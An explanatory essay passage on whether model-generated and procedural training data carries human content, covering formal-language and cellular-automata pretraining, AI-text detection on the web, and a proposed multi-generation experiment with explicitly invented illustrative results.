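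The hypothesis also faces a philosophical objection. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), it needs a stronger account of what fixes a representation's content. Without one, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a representation of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to.

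Human-like behaviour is better evidence of a human source when it is arbitrary, meaning that people could have done otherwise in the same world. A student model could plausibly separate vehicles from animals because they differ in the world it shares with people. That shared world is a poor explanation for the model writing "went" instead of "goed", or saying that a broken promise calls for an apology.

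### Training data with no human source

Some training data contains no human writing and does not come from a model trained on human writing. Training on it can still make a model better at human language, so the usefulness of generated data does not by itself show that the data has human content.

The simplest examples are formal languages, which are sets of strings that obey exact rules. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained models on such strings before ordinary pretraining, a stage they call pre-pretraining. They tried four languages:

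| Language | Example |
|---|---|
| Nested brackets of one type | ((())) |
| Nested brackets of many types | ([{}]) |
| Brackets that may cross, as long as each one closes | ([{])} |
| A sequence followed by its copy | 123123 |

The crossing brackets worked best. For a model with 160 million parameters that later trained on about 665 million tokens of web text, about 30 million tokens of brackets were enough, and much longer training on them did harm. The copying language didn't lower the loss at any length, and random strings raised it, so not every warm-up helps. All four formal languages also improved the model's grammar, measured by a test in which a model should give "Only Bill would ever complain" a higher probability than "Even Bill would ever complain". Adding the same amount of web text at the start didn't improve the model's grammar.

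In a larger run, a model with a billion parameters needed 1.10 billion tokens, including bracket tokens, to reach the loss that took 1.63 billion tokens without them. This saved 33% of the tokens, and each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of English.

Hu and colleagues also looked for what the model had kept from the brackets. Attention heads are the parts of a model that draw information from earlier tokens. After the bracket stage, they identified the half of the heads that mattered most for brackets. Once the model had also learned English, it predicted English much better with only those heads than with a random half. A plausible reason is that both tasks involve matching words or brackets that aren't next to each other. In "the keys to the old cabinet are missing", the verb has to agree with "keys", not "cabinet", much as a closing bracket has to match its opening one.

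Even simpler programs can help. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used tasks such as sorting a list or removing its duplicates. They call the results procedural data, to distinguish them from synthetic data written by trained models. After training on 2.1 million tokens of procedural data, a model needed only 55% of the usual 655 million tokens of web text to reach the same loss. It needed 67% of the usual data for code and 86% for mathematics. In a separate test with very small models, training on brackets first raised accuracy at looking up an item in a long list from about 10% to 98%. Shuffling each procedural sequence removed the benefit in these small-model tests, so the benefit came from the data's structure, not from which symbols it contained.

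Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used richer patterns in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. Each sequence starts with a grid of 12 by 12 cells in ten random colours. A small neural network with random weights repeatedly sets each cell's next colour from the cell and its eight neighbours. Every sequence has its own random network as its rule, so a model can't memorise the rule and has to infer it from the grids so far. The researchers kept only sequences that the compression program gzip could not shrink to half their size, which removed the most monotonous ones.

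Training on 164 million tokens of these grids before ordinary text, code or mathematics lowered the final perplexity by 4% to 6% in the main comparisons. The models also reached the baseline perplexity 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. Starting with about ten times as much web text (1.6 billion tokens) helped less. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that starts with text begins by learning shallow patterns, such as common word pairs, that the grids don't contain.

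The gains in reasoning were less even. Given 32 attempts at each problem, a model with 1.6 billion parameters solved 37.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 36.6% without the grids. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks with four attempts, the score rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. There was no significant gain on one programming test.

The two groups disagree about which layers provide the benefit. In Lee's models, most of it came from the attention layers, and keeping the other main layers' weights from the grid stage made web text harder to learn. Jiang and colleagues, who used different data and smaller models, found that those other layers helped most with natural language and attention helped most with code. Neither paper explains why the results differ.

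People still have some influence on such data. Hu and colleagues chose brackets because linguists use them to model how clauses nest in human sentences, and Lee and colleagues could adjust the complexity of the grids to suit the text that came afterwards. These choices add very little human information. The models learned vocabulary, facts and values later, from human text. Lee and colleagues hope eventually to do all of pretraining on clean synthetic data and to add meaning from a small, curated collection of human writing. A model would then learn about people only from that collection. The largest model in these experiments had three billion parameters and trained on 98 billion tokens, so nobody knows whether the savings would persist over the trillions of tokens that leading developers use.

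### Seven cases

The table applies the four criteria to seven kinds of training data. Most entries are judgements based on the experiments described so far, since nobody has measured all four for any of these kinds.

| Training data | Ancestry | Content | Dependence | Behaviour of a student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rewritten web page | Yes | High for facts, lower for tone | High: a different page gives a different text | Human-like, with a narrower style |
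| A textbook chapter composed from a prompt | Yes | Good for common knowledge, poor for rare details | Probably high, but only through the generator's weights | Human-like, with gaps in practical sense |
| A checked reasoning trace | Yes | Moderate: language and methods | High for the wording, none for the correct answer | Sound reasoning, often in an unnatural style |
| The tenth round of a replacement loop | Yes | Low for anything rare | Low on the first text, higher on the base model's corpus if each round restarts from it | Over-regular, impoverished English |
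| Number lists from a teacher with a trait | Yes | None that a reader can find | Yes, but mostly through accidents of the weights | A trait passes, mainly to close relatives of the teacher |
| AlphaZero's games against itself | Only the rules of the game | The rules | None on games that people played | Superhuman play |
| Formal languages and cellular automata | Only the program and the choice of it | Almost none | Almost none | No human language, but faster learning of it later |

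The answer for ancestry is nearly the same in every row. AlphaZero is an old example, but still the clearest one of skill learned without human records. As *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* explains, such a program corrects its own mistakes by searching further through the game.

Reasoning traces matter most for current practice because developers generate so many of them. A single trace can use human vocabulary, have a style that comes partly from the generator, and reach a result that depends on neither people nor the generator, so giving each document one label is of little use. Data stops being human-derived on a particular point when changing what people wrote about that point would no longer change what a student model learns about it. By that standard, a corpus could lose human opinions about espresso in the first round of generation but keep the human concept of a coffeehouse for many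 more rounds.

### Telling generated text from human text

A developer who collects web pages often can't tell whether a model wrote a page, let alone which row it belongs in. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and estimates that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. That share has lately grown by about eight percentage points a year. The share was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked ones, which include small businesses and personal pages.

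Getting such a figure takes more than running a detector and counting. If a share p of pages is generated, then

share flagged = p × (share of generated pages caught) + (1 − p) × (share of human pages flagged by mistake).

One of the detectors in the study caught only 15.1% of generated text in languages other than English. If it also flagged 1% of human pages, it would flag 4.4% of a collection in which 24% of pages were generated. Visokay and colleagues therefore didn't use it on those languages. They used crawls made before 2022, when hardly any pages were generated, to estimate how often detectors wrongly flag human pages. They used texts of known origin to estimate how often detectors catch generated text.

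AI-text detectors are more reliable for totals than for single pages. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) ran two versions of one company's detector on 62,370 English pages, and they agreed on 96% of them. Chance would produce much of that agreement, because both versions rated most pages as human. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.61. This implies that two detectors flagging pages at random, at the same rates, would have agreed on about 90%. The two versions still showed much the same rise in AI-written pages over time.

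AI-text detectors do worse on writing unlike their training data. According to *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), detectors trained on English wrongly flag human-written Kazakh as AI-generated and also miss generated Kazakh. Some of the study's supposedly human passages, all from before ChatGPT, read like machine translation and may not have had human authors.

Another approach, *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026), scores a whole corpus at once. It combines three signs of generated text: a smaller vocabulary, fewer rare phrases, and unusually close agreement among several small language models about how predictable each text is. Legal documents, clinical notes and computer code are repetitive even when people write them, so the method needs separate calibration for each. A simple threshold produced four times the intended rate of false alarms, and a more careful one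 brought the rate close to the target. The tests were small. Most of the generated text came from a single round of generation, so the score can't show how many models lie between a text and its last human author.

Even a perfect detector of generated text would not show whether the content came from people. Detectors mostly respond to style, such as the narrow band of probabilities in which Wu and Khatua found model-written replies. If a model rephrased a gardener's advice, the result would count as generated, although every fact in it came from the gardener. After fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 produced imitations of nineteenth-century prose that mostly passed as authentic. Developers who used a detector to remove generated pages would therefore lose the gardener's advice and keep most of the imitations.

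### A direct test of dependence

Researchers could test dependence directly, at a small scale, by changing the human writing used for training and following the change through several models. The change should concern something arbitrary, so that neither a shared world nor a shared architecture could produce the result, and it should not require inventing any text. For example, some people write that friends should split a restaurant bill equally, and others that everyone should pay for what they ate. From one large collection of human writing, researchers could build corpus A by removing the passages that favour separate payment, and corpus B by removing those that favour equal shares. They would match the number of passages on each side and leave everything else alone, so both corpora would consist entirely of human writing.

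They would then train three generators on each corpus, each starting from different random weights. Each generator would write a new corpus, using the same prompts for both groups. A new student model would train on that text alone, then write the text for the next round. Five rounds would take 36 pretraining runs, including the generators. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) used a related design in *Injecting structural hints* to isolate the effect of one kind of data. They trained small models on a single formal structure before any human language, then measured how easily each learned English, Japanese and Basque.

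Small models are bad at conversation, so the researchers would do better to compare the probabilities each student model assigns to two endings of a sentence about a restaurant bill. The table shows invented results, given as the share of probability assigned to the ending in which the bill is split equally.

| Result | Corpus A | Corpus B | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators | 80% | 20% | The human difference at the start |
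| Round 5, gap remains | 78% | 22% | Students still learn the norm from people |
| Round 5, gap closes | 70% | 70% | The models' own tendency, or the prompts, now decide |
| Round 5, gap widens | 97% | 3% | The norm is still human, but its strength isn't |

In the third row, 70% might be quite close to what people think on average. A test of behaviour alone would then classify those students as human-like. Only comparing the two chains would show that the human corpus no longer made any difference.

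A few variations would connect the test to current practice. If the same judge selected the text in both chains, the experiment would show whether selection removes human differences that the judge was never meant to affect. Adding human text that never mentions restaurant bills to every round would show whether general human writing preserves a particular norm. If researchers deleted every generated passage about paying for meals, any remaining gap would have to come from related attitudes, such as views on fairness among friends, or from hidden signals, which should be weak here because each student starts from new random weights.

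The same design could track a concept and a style as well as the value. The concept could be "dinner", which some English speakers use for the midday meal and others for the evening one, and the style could be how people sign off their letters. The three differences would probably fade at different speeds. Researchers would have to make them equally common in the original corpora, or "dinner" might outlast the norm about restaurant bills simply because people write the word more often.
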